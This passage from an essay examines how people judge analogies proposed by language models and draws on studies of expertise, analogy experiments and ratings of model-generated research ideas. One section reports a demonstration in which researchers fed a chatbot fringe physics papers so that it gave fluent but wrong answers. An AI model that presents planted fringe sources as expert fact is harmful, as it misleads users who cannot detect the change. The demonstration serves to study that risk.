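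Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident, because they know that they lack relevant evidence or skills. Of the three defences he considers, one is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which is plainly false when the analogy comes from that field. Another is that their own field's evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne thinks this is rare in ongoing debates, but a pharmacologist could have such evidence, though only after enough concentrations have been measured.

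The remaining defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target after its depth changed. He concludes that people have good reason to expect their skills to transfer if they know that the two situations share a deep structure. But someone judging an analogy is trying to find out whether the two fields share a structure, so they can't assume that to defend their judgement.

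Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. In another study that Ballantyne cites, experimenters put a trick question among ordinary mathematics problems: if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the students answered with a number. Similarly, groundwater software would compute concentrations from tumour data even if the result meant nothing.

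Ballantyne says people may investigate a question in another field without holding a confident opinion on it, which fits Bartha's view that a good analogy justifies further investigation. They may also make conditional claims. A pharmacologist could say that the idea is worth a trial if the software can represent leaky capillaries, and let someone who knows the software judge whether it can. Since the most important questions probably require trespassing on other fields, Ballantyne suggests that perhaps nobody should do it alone. An answer is more reasonable to believe if a colleague from the other field tests it and finds it plausible. He admits that this brings back Goldman's problem, because the trespasser has to know whether the colleague represents the field well. If a user asks the model to play the part of the hydrogeologist, its agreement may add very little support for the answer.

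Levy and Varley reply in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can defend themselves with relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they don't think this is enough. A justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer, where deferring means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. This seems to describe a careful pharmacologist, who would read some hydrogeology, find out what hydrogeologists argue about, and give their objections a lot of weight. A single proposal from a model is a poor guide to those debates. The user can ask the model about them, but then has to trust its account of them too.

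### Fields without a test for outsiders

Track records are useful only where outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces results that an ordinary adult can judge, and subtle if it doesn't. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Number theory is probably subtle, since most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

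People can sometimes assess a subtle field through another field that depends on it. Most of us can't evaluate particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise another expert. He suggests morality and aesthetics as likely cases, and perhaps philosophy.

On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, a complete novice has no way to find good advice. Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful there. Most people who ask for moral advice, for example, already know something about morality. They can notice that a friend keeps raising considerations they had missed and later accept as important, which gives them a reason to think the friend has better judgment. But people who start out badly wrong may choose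 advisers who share their errors, and the advice will then reinforce those errors. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. The same could happen to a person who misunderstands an idea from another field, asks a model about it, and keeps the explanations that fit the misunderstanding.

Trusting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen discusses computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which people listened to everyone. This helped only if the simulations assumed that more confident people were more often right. For it to help with a language model, the model's more confidently worded answers would have to be right more often.

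The best reply to Nguyen is that few fields, if any, are true islands, which he concedes is possible. Hydrogeology and pharmacology certainly aren't, since anyone can read the water level in a well and a laboratory can measure a drug in a blood sample. The user can therefore usually check an analogy between empirical fields by testing the borrowed idea in the target field. Nguyen's argument has more force when the target field offers no such test, as when a model borrows an idea from evolutionary biology to answer a moral question. A new pairing of two testable fields can also resemble an island until someone runs the test, because there is no record of success to look at and no established group of people who know both fields. Nguyen calls fields that are nearly islands "cognitive swamps". His example is high-end finance, whose failures outsiders recognised only after the mortgage crash.

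### Chatbots with fringe physics

Collins and colleagues wanted to show how easily a chatbot can give wrong scientific answers that look expert. They adapted a commercial chatbot into two versions, one for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime) and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1, they gave each version a small set of fringe physics papers and told it to rely on them. Two physicists on the team wrote eleven questions and marked the full answers out of ten for correctness.

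The ordinary version of the chatbot scored between 6 and 10. The adapted versions scored between 0 and 2 on gravitational waves and close to zero on the fine-structure constant. For example, when asked whether the constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together, the ordinary chatbot said there is no theoretical basis for this, while the adapted one said yes and described several constructions. Some answers were only partly wrong, which perhaps made them harder to spot. When asked whether the LIGO observatory has detected gravitational waves, the adapted version accepted that the signals were real but attributed them to vibrations in a field or the vacuum, whereas physicists attribute them to ripples in spacetime.

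Collins and colleagues argue that no scientist can test everything they rely on, so scientists have to know whom to trust and which papers to ignore. They learn this largely by spending time with other specialists face to face. Outsiders lack that experience, and so do language models, which learn from text. On this view, models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream writing dominates the internet, and they would have no basis for rejecting fringe work if the balance of the text changed.

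The demonstration supports part of this by showing that someone can make a chatbot give fluent, badly wrong answers without much technical effort, and that a user might not know about the change. This weakens two of Goldman's kinds of evidence. A user who trusted the adapted version because GPT-5.1 does well on science tests would be relying on a credential that no longer applied. They also couldn't consider the interests of whoever had adapted it. Collins and colleagues say there is no reason to think anyone is likely to come across these particular chatbots at present.

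It gives weaker support to the claim that judgement needs face-to-face experience. The ordinary chatbot had no such experience and still did well, though on questions with established answers. The adapted versions followed their instructions, and a physicist given the same instructions would presumably have written something similar. Their answers therefore can't show that a model without those instructions would fail to tell good papers from bad.

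A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant. The team asked several unaltered models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none flagged that the signal from such a heavy system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Models from later in 2026 may do better. The errors also concern facts that a physicist could write down and a model could learn from text, so they don't show that the missing knowledge is social. Harry Collins, who set the question, is better evidence for the social view. He is not a physicist, but he has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed tests that required him to answer questions as one of them would.

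The paper also claims that lay readers couldn't tell the fringe answers from the ordinary ones. Its evidence is that the co-authors who aren't physicists say they couldn't have told them apart without help. That is plausible, but the team didn't show the answers to any other lay readers, so it didn't measure how often outsiders would accept them or how confident they would be.

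## Experiments on picking the right analogy

Measuring how well people judge analogies requires cases with known right answers. Psychologists have mostly used short stories and puzzles, because they can decide in advance which story shares a causal pattern with which problem. Their experiments separate the ability to think of a useful analogy from the ability to recognise a good one that someone else supplies. A language model does much of the work of thinking of analogies, so its user relies mainly on the second ability.

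### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send several weak beams from different directions that meet at the tumour. Some participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

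About 10% of people solve the puzzle without the story, about 30% solve it after reading the story, and about 75% solve it if the experimenter also hints that the story might help, according to the summary in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993). Pedone (2001) gives similar figures, with the hint adding roughly 50 percentage points. Most people who read the story could therefore apply it, but many didn't think of it until they got the hint.

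A model that offers an analogy serves the same purpose as the hint in these experiments, but the hint was always right. Nobody told participants that an irrelevant story might help, so the 75% shows that people can use a sound analogy but doesn't show whether they can reject an unsound one. The experiments measured something close to recall (the share of sound analogies accepted) and couldn't measure precision (the share of accepted analogies that are sound).

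Even this standard example is an imperfect match, because the general wants to protect his soldiers from their surroundings, while the doctor wants to protect the surroundings from the rays. Mark Keane's later replication dealt with this difference and found much the same results, so a mismatch in purpose doesn't always prevent transfer.

### Rating stories about hawks and countries

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested both abilities on the same material. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The researchers wrote four variations on each story. All four kept the individual events, such as an attack and a gift, but differed in whether they kept the same kinds of characters and the same causal pattern.

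In the second experiment, 36 students read 20 such stories and 12 others. A week later they read one variation of each of the 20 and wrote down any original story that came to mind. Another 20 people read the originals and variations side by side and rated how sound each match was. The instructions defined a match as sound if someone who knew the first story could predict what happens in the second.

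| What the variation shares with the hawk story | Plot | Mean soundness (1 to 5) | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal pattern | An eagle wins peace by giving feathers to her attacker | 4.41 | 56% |
| Causal pattern only | A country wins peace by selling computers to its attacker | 4.16 | 12% |
| Characters only | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who then shoots her | 2.70 | 53% |
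| Neither | A country sells computers to a neighbour, which then invades | 2.58 | 9% |

People judged how sound a match was largely by the causal pattern, even though characters largely determined which stories they remembered. Sharing the causal pattern raised the soundness rating by more than one and a half points, while sharing characters made no significant difference. People were therefore good at recognising a kind of analogy that they rarely came up with on their own.

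This is the most encouraging result for someone who gets analogies from a model, but the task was easy. The raters had both stories in front of them, and the stories involved gifts, threats and promises, which everyone understands. They didn't have to check whether details in the stories were true, such as a hunter's need for feathers. Gentner and colleagues also ran nine sets of stories through a computer program that compares only the form of the statements. It scored the analogy above the surface match in all nine, as people did, and the difference between its scores correlated with the size of people's preference (r = 0.73). A reader could therefore produce ratings like these without checking any facts.

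Another experiment shows how much having the source at hand helps. A week after reading the original stories, 27 students saw pairs of variations and chose the one that better matched a story they had read. When both variations had familiar characters, they picked the one with the right causal pattern 82% of the time. When the characters had changed, they did so 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers concluded that the students had stored the causal patterns but couldn't recall them when the characters were unfamiliar. Someone who half remembers how groundwater software works may have similar trouble, and would do better reading the model's proposal alongside a description of the software.

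The finding about memory is less settled than the one about ratings. Gentner notes in her encyclopedia entry that other researchers later disputed it, partly because scientists at work seem to think of deep analogies more often than students in laboratories do. The dispute matters less here because it is about how people find analogies, not how well they judge them.

### What expertise adds

People seem to judge analogies less well when the material requires specialist knowledge. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Stephen Reed, who asked people to rate how useful one mathematics problem would be for solving another. Participants sometimes preferred a problem that looked similar but needed a different solution over one that looked different but worked the same way. In a 1988 study, Laura Novick found that people with more mathematical skill were quicker to reject such misleading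 examples. Gentner and colleagues suggest that Reed's participants may not have known enough mathematics to recognise a sound analogy.

*Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) examines how expertise affects the analogies people produce. Participants completed the sentence "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___." A good causal answer is hot water rising in a cold sea, since both the balloon and the hot water are less dense than what surrounds them. A typical non-causal answer is a kite, because it is also in the air. Density differences explain much in geoscience, so the researchers expected geoscientists to think of them unprompted. They used catching a cold as a comparison because its causes are common knowledge and no group specialised in them. In half the conditions they asked for any analogy, and in the rest they asked for one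 based on a shared cause.

| Group | Balloon, no prompt | Balloon, asked for a cause | Cold, no prompt | Cold, asked for a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Less experienced geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| People without a science degree | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

The balloon percentages include only answers that gave a correct physical cause. The expert geoscientists' advantage disappeared when the question was about colds, so it probably came from knowing geoscience rather than from a general talent for analogy. The vision scientists knew why balloons float but almost never used this knowledge until someone asked for a cause.

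Asking people for a cause also didn't give them knowledge they lacked. Of the 64 people without a science degree who received the prompt, 10 gave a correct physical cause and 7 gave a wrong one. Of the expert geoscientists who received it, 26 gave a correct cause and 3 gave a wrong one. An outsider who looks for a causal link may therefore find one that doesn't exist.

The groups differed in more than expertise. The researchers recruited them in different years, changed the instructions for the vision scientists, and tested the geoscientists at geoscience conferences, where density may have been on their minds. The setting can't explain everything, because the less experienced geoscientists were at the same conferences and still did worse on the balloon. Although producing an analogy is different from judging one, the vision scientists' results suggest that an outsider who has the relevant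 knowledge may still fail to apply it to a model's analogy.

### Two stories and two problems

People in the radiation experiments had only one story to apply, but real problems usually suggest several. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone manufacturer that wants to charge customers by the flight hour and do the maintenance itself. Rolls-Royce, which kept ownership of its jet engines and charged airlines for their use, is a better analogy than the obvious one, razors and blades. A razor company sells a durable product and then earns a steady income from it, but that income comes from profitable blades, while maintenance would be a cost to the drone company. The researchers call choosing between such analogies "matching".

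In one experiment, 199 business students received two stories and one of two problems. The first story was the radiation problem with its solution, which involves splitting something up and making the parts converge. It fitted a problem about supplying a factory in a city. The second story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. It fitted a human-resources problem about a pilot study. Each story was therefore right for one problem and wrong for the other. The students summarised both stories and then had six minutes to write solutions to their problem. Some were also told that they could use one of the stories, but not which one.

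The researchers tested eight language models with the same procedure. Three of them (o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The others included GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. There were 16 runs for each combination of problem and hint, for a total of 512 trials.

Only 6.3% of students solved the factory problem without a hint, and 8.7% solved it with one. On the human-resources problem, the hint raised the rate from 20.3% to 37%. In a 1983 experiment by Gick and Holyoak with only one story, the rates were 29% without a hint and 50% with one. Sen and colleagues think that having to choose between stories may partly explain the difference, but their problems were also new and may have been harder. With a hint, the reasoning models had success rates between 60% and 100%.

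After each problem, the researchers asked which story, if any, the solver had used. These are the answers of the 107 students who had no hint:

| | Radiation story | Dolphin story |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the problem, and the student claimed to use it | 3 | 13 |
| Right for the problem, but the student didn't claim to use it | 45 | 46 |
| Wrong for the problem, but the student claimed to use it | 4 | 0 |
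| Wrong for the problem, and the student didn't claim to use it | 55 | 48 |
| Precision | 3 of 7 (43%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Recall | 3 of 48 (6%) | 13 of 59 (22%) |

Across both stories, students were right in 16 of the 20 cases where they claimed to use one, a precision of 80%. They used the right story in only 16 of 107 cases, a recall of 15%. Sen and colleagues describe this as high precision and low recall.

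The description fits the dolphin story but not the radiation story. The radiation story was right for 48 of the 107 students, so random claims would have been right 45% of the time. The students' claims were right 43% of the time. Students claimed the story about equally often when it was right (6%) and when it was wrong (7%), so there is no sign that they could tell the difference. With only seven claims, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct claims is wide, from about 10% to 82%.

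The table also relies on what people said they had done. A solution rate of 20.3% means that 12 of the 59 students solved the human-resources problem, yet 13 said they had used the dolphin story on it. At least one student therefore named the right story without solving the problem. Others may have used a story without realising it.

With a hint, the students' precision was between 70% and 75% and their recall between 20% and 40%. Nearly all the models had a recall close to 100% with a hint, meaning that they almost always picked the right story, but they also picked the wrong one fairly often. Without a hint, most models had a recall and precision near zero. The reasoning models improved most with the hint, reaching a precision as high as 90%, similar to or higher than the students'.

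A model can reach 100% recall by saying yes every time, so that score doesn't by itself show good judgment. Sen and colleagues suspect that the models did something similar, treating permission to use a story as an instruction to use one.

The smallest model, Mistral 7B, had a recall of zero but an overall accuracy of 80% to 100%. If each story was right in half the trials, as the design implies, zero recall would limit accuracy to 50%. The researchers may have counted the models' cases differently from the students', for example by treating a story as right only if the model's answer used its causal pattern. If so, the recall figures for students and models would measure different things.

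The scoring of solutions seems less of a problem. GPT-5, which wasn't one of the eight models, compared each answer with the intended causal pattern. Its scores agreed with earlier human coding for 82% of the students' answers and up to 93% of the models' answers. Some scores may be wrong, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 9% and more than 60% on the factory problem.

### Coherent mappings that miss the problem

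Sen and colleagues then read the answers from the trials with a hint and found 84 wrong transfers among the models' 256 answers, about one in three. They could classify 82 of them. Some relied on surface similarity. One answer went from the "targeted beams" in the radiation story to "targeted training programs" for staff, which share little more than the word "targeted".

The reasoning models more often made a different mistake, matching the causal structure incorrectly. This accounted for between 50% and 100% of their wrong transfers, depending on the model and problem. In one recurring error, the model described how the doctor replaces one strong beam with several weaker ones. It derived the principle that one size doesn't fit all and proposed that the company replace its general training programme with a separate one for each department.

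This advice is coherent and might even be sensible, but it doesn't address the flaw in the company's evidence. The company needed to ask which cases were missing from the results it could see. Using the same results to design training for each department would repeat the original mistake.

Bartha's first condition, that the arguer state why the source works, would expose the error. Splitting the beam works because each weak beam is harmless alone and their effects add up where they meet. Nothing in the training proposal combines in this way, so the model has kept the splitting but dropped the convergence that makes it work. A reader can see this without expertise in radiology, because the story explains why weak beams are needed. The error would be harder to spot if the reader had only the model's description of the source, and that description left out the convergence. A reader might also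 accept the advice because tailored training sounds reasonable, without checking whether the analogy supports it.

Structural detail is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's analogy is right. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven models to design products, sometimes with inspiration from a random source such as a cactus. People tended to borrow the source's surface features, while the models tended to borrow its structures and functions. Because the sources were random, no pairing was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would choose the right source. A reader who has learned to distrust surface likeness may find the models' analogies more convincing because of their structure, even when they are wrong in the way the training proposal was.

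Checking a model's consistency may not help much either. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve mathematics and programming problems by first writing and solving a similar problem. They tested whether six statistical measures of the models' uncertainty, computed from the text alone, could separate correct answers from wrong ones. The two best measures averaged about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ordering.

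The best measure detected errors better when applied to the model's invented example alone than to the whole answer, which included the transfer. For GPT-4 on mathematics, it scored 0.39 on the example and 0.20 on the whole answer. This suggests that errors are harder to detect once the answer includes the transfer, which is also the step an outsider finds hardest to check. Chen and colleagues take it to mean that the models become less certain when they transfer the solution, but the score reflects how well the measure detects errors, not how certain the model is. Both models are old, and the results cover only mathematics and programming.

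### Should models retrieve and people filter?

Sen and colleagues propose that models generate many candidate analogies and people choose among them. The idea is attractive because people rarely think of distant analogies and models produce them easily. The hawk stories also support it, because people rated the sound matches clearly higher when they could read both stories.

The strategy experiment gives the proposal little support, because nobody in it filtered a model's suggestions. The students tried to solve a problem and then reported which story they had used. Those who claimed a story had usually thought of applying it themselves, and nobody had given them a fluent argument for the wrong one. Their precision might well have been lower if a model had given them one. Sen and colleagues leave this question to future research, including whether people would trust the model's analogies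 too readily.

Even if people filtered as well as the students did, they would discard many good ideas. At the top of their range with a hint, the students had a recall of 40% and a precision of 75%. Since each story was right about half the time, these figures imply that students accepted about 13% of the wrong pairings. Suppose a reader accepted sound and unsound analogies at the same rates, and a model produced 100 analogies, of which 30 were sound. The reader would accept 12 sound ones and about 9 unsound ones. Precision would fall to 56%, and the reader would reject 18 of the 30 sound analogies.

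The reasoning models might filter better than that. A recall of 100% and a precision of 90% imply that a model accepts all the right pairings and about 11% of the wrong ones. With the same 100 analogies, it would accept all 30 sound ones and about 8 unsound ones, for a precision of 79%. This calculation uses the best model results and assumes that the researchers counted the models' cases as they counted the students', which the Mistral result puts in doubt. Still, the case for a human filter depends on people being better at rejecting false matches, and the reasoning models were roughly as good by this measure. Current models are much stronger than these, and Sen and colleagues expect the differences to shift.

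They also suggest giving human filtering more weight where a false analogy would be expensive, as in a major investment. In a crisis, however, missing a good idea may be worse than considering a few bad ones. They add that people who want to keep their own ability to find analogies could search separately from the model and then compare results. Searching separately would also give people a view of the problem before they read the model's argument.

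None of these experiments tests whether people can judge an analogy without knowing its source. The students were novices in strategy, but they had read and summarised both stories, which contained everything they needed to see why each solution worked and didn't depend on a field's hidden assumptions. A pharmacologist judging the groundwater proposal has only the model's summary of the source. To test the proposed division of labour, experimenters would have to give specialists a mixture of sound and unsound analogies from unfamiliar fields, each with the model's best argument for it, and count how many of each kind they accepted.

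## Ratings of model-made analogies, and what happened when they were used

Researchers have more often asked people to rate a model's analogies, or the ideas that came from them, than to tell sound analogies from unsound ones. Ratings are quick to collect, but they help a user only if highly rated ideas turn out better than poorly rated ones. A few studies have recorded both the ratings and what happened when the ideas were used.

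### GPT-3 analogies for design problems

In a 2023 study, Ding and colleagues wrote six design problems, on subjects such as food insecurity and local tourism, and divided each into a stakeholder, a context, a goal and an obstacle. They had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, generate analogous problems with the same four parts. For a problem about travel agencies that couldn't find staff after the pandemic, one analogy described a farmer who couldn't afford pesticides. Four runs with different prompts produced 480 analogies.

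A researcher with expertise in creativity tools read all of them and guessed which might help someone rethink the problem. The team then gave 108 analogies from one run to 110 people recruited online. Each person described a problem, proposed a solution, read an analogy, said how it changed their understanding, and proposed another solution. They rated the analogy's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and repeated the exercise with a second analogy, for 220 responses in all.

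The median rating was 4. People added something to their description of the problem in 84% of responses and rejected part of it in 10%. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the analogies, because nobody did the task without an analogy. The instructions also asked people what they might add or change, and most people who look at a problem again will find something. Nobody assessed whether the later solutions were better than the earlier ones.

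The expert's advance guesses did not predict the helpfulness ratings. The correlation was −0.027 (p = 0.69), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.11 based on 220 responses. The test was weak, though, because the expert had approved 92 of the 109 analogies from which the team drew its sample. With so few analogies expected to fail, even a correlation of 0.11 would mean that approved analogies scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others. The data are therefore consistent with the expert having a little skill at prediction, but not much.

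Ding and colleagues add that the expert may have been a poor judge, or that it may be hard to predict what someone else will find useful. The second explanation seems likely, because how much an analogy helps depends on what the reader has already thought of, which the expert couldn't know. Whether an analogy is sound doesn't depend on the reader in this way, so the result doesn't show that experts are bad at judging soundness.

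### How a poor analogy can help

The farmer and the travel agency have little in common except that someone has relaxed a restriction, and a shortage of pesticides doesn't help explain a shortage of staff. But the farmer's lack of money led one participant to a new diagnosis: the agency could find staff but couldn't afford to pay them, and it couldn't earn the money without staff. An owner could check this against the agency's accounts without knowing anything about farming.

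This is the best argument for using incorrect analogies. A flawed analogy can still suggest a good idea, and if the user can check that idea independently, the analogy's errors do no harm. A user who rejected every flawed analogy would needlessly lose some good ideas. One participant wrote that the comparison had opened "new mental doors", only one of which led to a workable solution. One workable solution is worth a few minutes' reading, and for this purpose finding more good ideas matters more than avoiding bad ones.

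The argument no longer applies when someone believes the idea because of the analogy. Another participant with the travel agency problem read about a child who refuses to take medicine, and decided that the owner should win former employees back with personal letters. The analogy about the farmer had suggested that the agency had a problem with money, while this one suggested a problem with persuasion. Both diagnoses are plausible, but neither analogy is evidence for them. An owner who relied only on the analogy about the child might spend months writing letters to people who wanted higher wages.

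The time it takes to check an idea also matters. An owner can look at the accounts in an afternoon, but a laboratory may need months to test an idea about a cancer drug, and can test only a few. So it needs to know which analogies are likely to work before it starts.

### Product ideas rated without their analogies

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with random sources, 140 people and seven models proposed new features for ten everyday products. About half of the people drew on a random source, and the rest started from a user need. The models did both. Together they produced 2,800 ideas, half of them from people. The team recruited 1,002 other people to rate the ideas from 1 to 5 and excluded 108 who failed attention checks. About ten people rated each idea.

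The raters found the models' ideas more original and more useful than people's, but less feasible. Using a random source raised people's average originality rating from 2.57 to 2.93, but made no reliable difference to the models overall. The best model, o3, averaged 3.83 with a random source.

More original ideas tended to be rated less feasible (correlation −0.74), but originality had almost no correlation with utility (−0.08). The tradeoff was largest for people working from random sources, whose most original ideas scored 0.81 points lower on utility than the models' most original ideas. One idea from this group was a green desk, inspired by a pickle, that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for utility.

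All of these ratings are of product ideas, not analogies, because o3 first rewrote each idea as a short product description and removed any mention of the source. For example, one idea began with a cactus whose spines collect moisture from the air. The rewritten version describes only a backpack that collects moisture as the wearer moves, stores it for drinking and provides gentle cooling. This made the comparison between people and models fairer, but it also meant that raters couldn't be persuaded by the comparison to a cactus or notice how a backpack differs from a cactus.

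One of the researchers scored each idea from a random source, also from 1 to 5, on how far it carried over a mechanism rather than an appearance. Among people's ideas, each extra point went with a utility rating about 0.21 points higher. Raters therefore tended to prefer ideas that carried over a mechanism even when they couldn't see the analogy, so a persuasive analogy can't be the only reason such ideas appeal to people.

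Nobody built the ideas, so we don't know whether they would work. When the team split the raters into random halves, the two halves largely agreed (a reliability of 0.80 for feasibility), but both could still be wrong. For instance, condensing half a litre of water releases about 1.2 million joules of heat, which the backpack would have to get rid of before it could cool anyone. An engineer might see this immediately, but the team told the raters to rely on intuition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might rate the ideas differently.

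### Experts' ratings of biomedical proposals

Shen and colleagues tested their analogy procedure on 50 biomedical research problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared it with a plain request for solutions and with a prompt that asked for methods from other fields without mentioning analogies. To measure novelty, they searched for related papers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether anyone had already applied the proposed method to the problem. The table gives the share of proposals that Claude classed as novel.

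| Model | Plain request | Methods from other fields | Analogy procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

A proposal is novel in this sense if nobody seems to have tried it. This is sometimes because nobody thought of it, and sometimes because people who know both fields can see it wouldn't work.

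Four biomedical AI researchers also compared 50 pairs of proposals, each with one from the analogy procedure and one from the request for methods from other fields. Two of the researchers read each pair. They judged the analogy-based proposal more novel 78% of the time, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.445, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They considered 67% of the analogy-based proposals a reasonable approach to the problem, compared with 86% of the others.

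These researchers were much like the pharmacologist with the groundwater proposal, in that they knew the target domain but the sources came from dozens of fields. They agreed little about which analogy-based proposals were reasonable (kappa 0.155, compared with 0.416 for the other proposals). If each researcher says yes to 67% of proposals, two of them will agree on 56% by chance. A kappa of 0.155 raises this only to about 63%, so they would disagree on the other 37%. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy could not have exceeded about 81%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 93% for the other proposals. Actual accuracy may have been much lower, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

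The researchers were told to count a proposal as reasonable if its underlying idea was relevant, even if it would need changes, so the 67% is also not an estimate of how many proposals would work. Their instructions said they were not expected to be experts in every field.

Shen and colleagues then checked whether their model judge's scores matched people's. For novelty, they used 98 ideas about language processing that experts had already scored. The model's yes-or-no verdict matched the experts' median verdict 60% of the time, while pairs of experts matched each other 57% of the time. The model did about as well as an expert, but experts often disagree about novelty, and the test ideas came from a different field.

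Another four biomedical AI researchers judged the quality of the analogies by comparing ones the model had scored high with ones it had scored low. They agreed with the model's scores 89% of the time about which analogy linked more distant fields, and 76% of the time about which was more novel. They agreed only 60% of the time about "structural depth", or how well defined and meaningful the mapping is. They also agreed with each other slightly less often than chance would predict (a kappa of −0.133).

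Of the qualities people rated, structural depth comes closest to soundness. The comparisons should also have been easy, since each paired an analogy from the model's top quarter with one from its bottom quarter. But the 60% represents only 21 of 35 votes, with a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 74%, and raters were told that a quick scan was often enough. People might do better with more time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that model judges vary substantially between tasks and need checking against human ratings, but these human ratings of structural depth were too inconsistent to serve as that check.

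### Four proposals that somebody tried

Besides collecting ratings, Shen and colleagues implemented proposals for four other problems. The coding agent Claude Code did the programming with little human guidance.

| Problem | Borrowed method | Main result | Less favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a chemical | Mixture models, from economics | Added to an existing model, it cut the error in the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 | Used alone, it scored 0.08 on the average change in gene activity; the existing model scored 0.47 |
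| Finding which signals between cells take effect | Signal-to-noise analysis, from telecommunications | It beat all 14 published methods on one measure | It was only competitive on the other measure |
| Measuring how one side of a mouse's brain influences the other | A causal-discovery method, by analogy with communication networks | Its results correlated with those of a published method (0.729) | It predicted the mouse's behaviour about as well as that method (0.335 and 0.317) |
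| Predicting the activity of short DNA-like chains | Piece-square tables, from chess | It beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons | With extra features, it matched or beat the best published score in only 4 of 12 |

These results, including a large one on individual cells, show that a proposal from a distant field can be worth trying and can succeed without a good mapping.

In a chess program, a piece-square table gives each piece a value that depends on its square. The program blends one table for the opening with another for the endgame as the game progresses. Shen and colleagues instead blended two sets of values according to how near each unit is to the middle or the ends of the chain, so position on the chain replaced the stage of the game. The new features improved the predictions, although a chess programmer would probably object that the stage belongs to the whole game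 and not to a square. A loose analogy also helped in the design study, but here the researchers could measure the benefit.

A mixture model describes a population as a combination of several groups, and statisticians use such models in many fields. A statistician working with biologists could have suggested one without mentioning economics, so success in the target domain is better evidence for the method than for the analogy.

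The four successes don't give a success rate. Shen and colleagues say they implemented "one promising solution per problem", but not who decided which solutions were promising, how many they considered or whether any failed. If 30% of proposals would beat an existing method on some measure, the chance that four randomly chosen proposals would all succeed would be below 1%. If a team instead tried five proposals for each problem and reported the best, the chance of succeeding on all four problems would be 48%. Nothing suggests that the team did this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many proposals failed.

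The implemented proposals also came from a different system than the rated ones. Shen and colleagues replaced the models that searched for solutions with Perplexity Deep Research, because those models had invented sources and code. The ratings and implementations therefore can't show whether the proposals that experts find reasonable are the ones that work.

Selective testing causes a similar problem. According to *rTaste* (2026), some newer research systems record a predicted result for each hypothesis, run small pilots, and fully test only the best-supported hypotheses. Nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have worked. A team that tests only its favourites can measure precision if it reports its failures, but not recall.

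### Ratings before and after the experiments

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ratings of the same research ideas before and after someone carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Experts wrote some, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas in an earlier study. For the new study, the team randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

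| Mean score, 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

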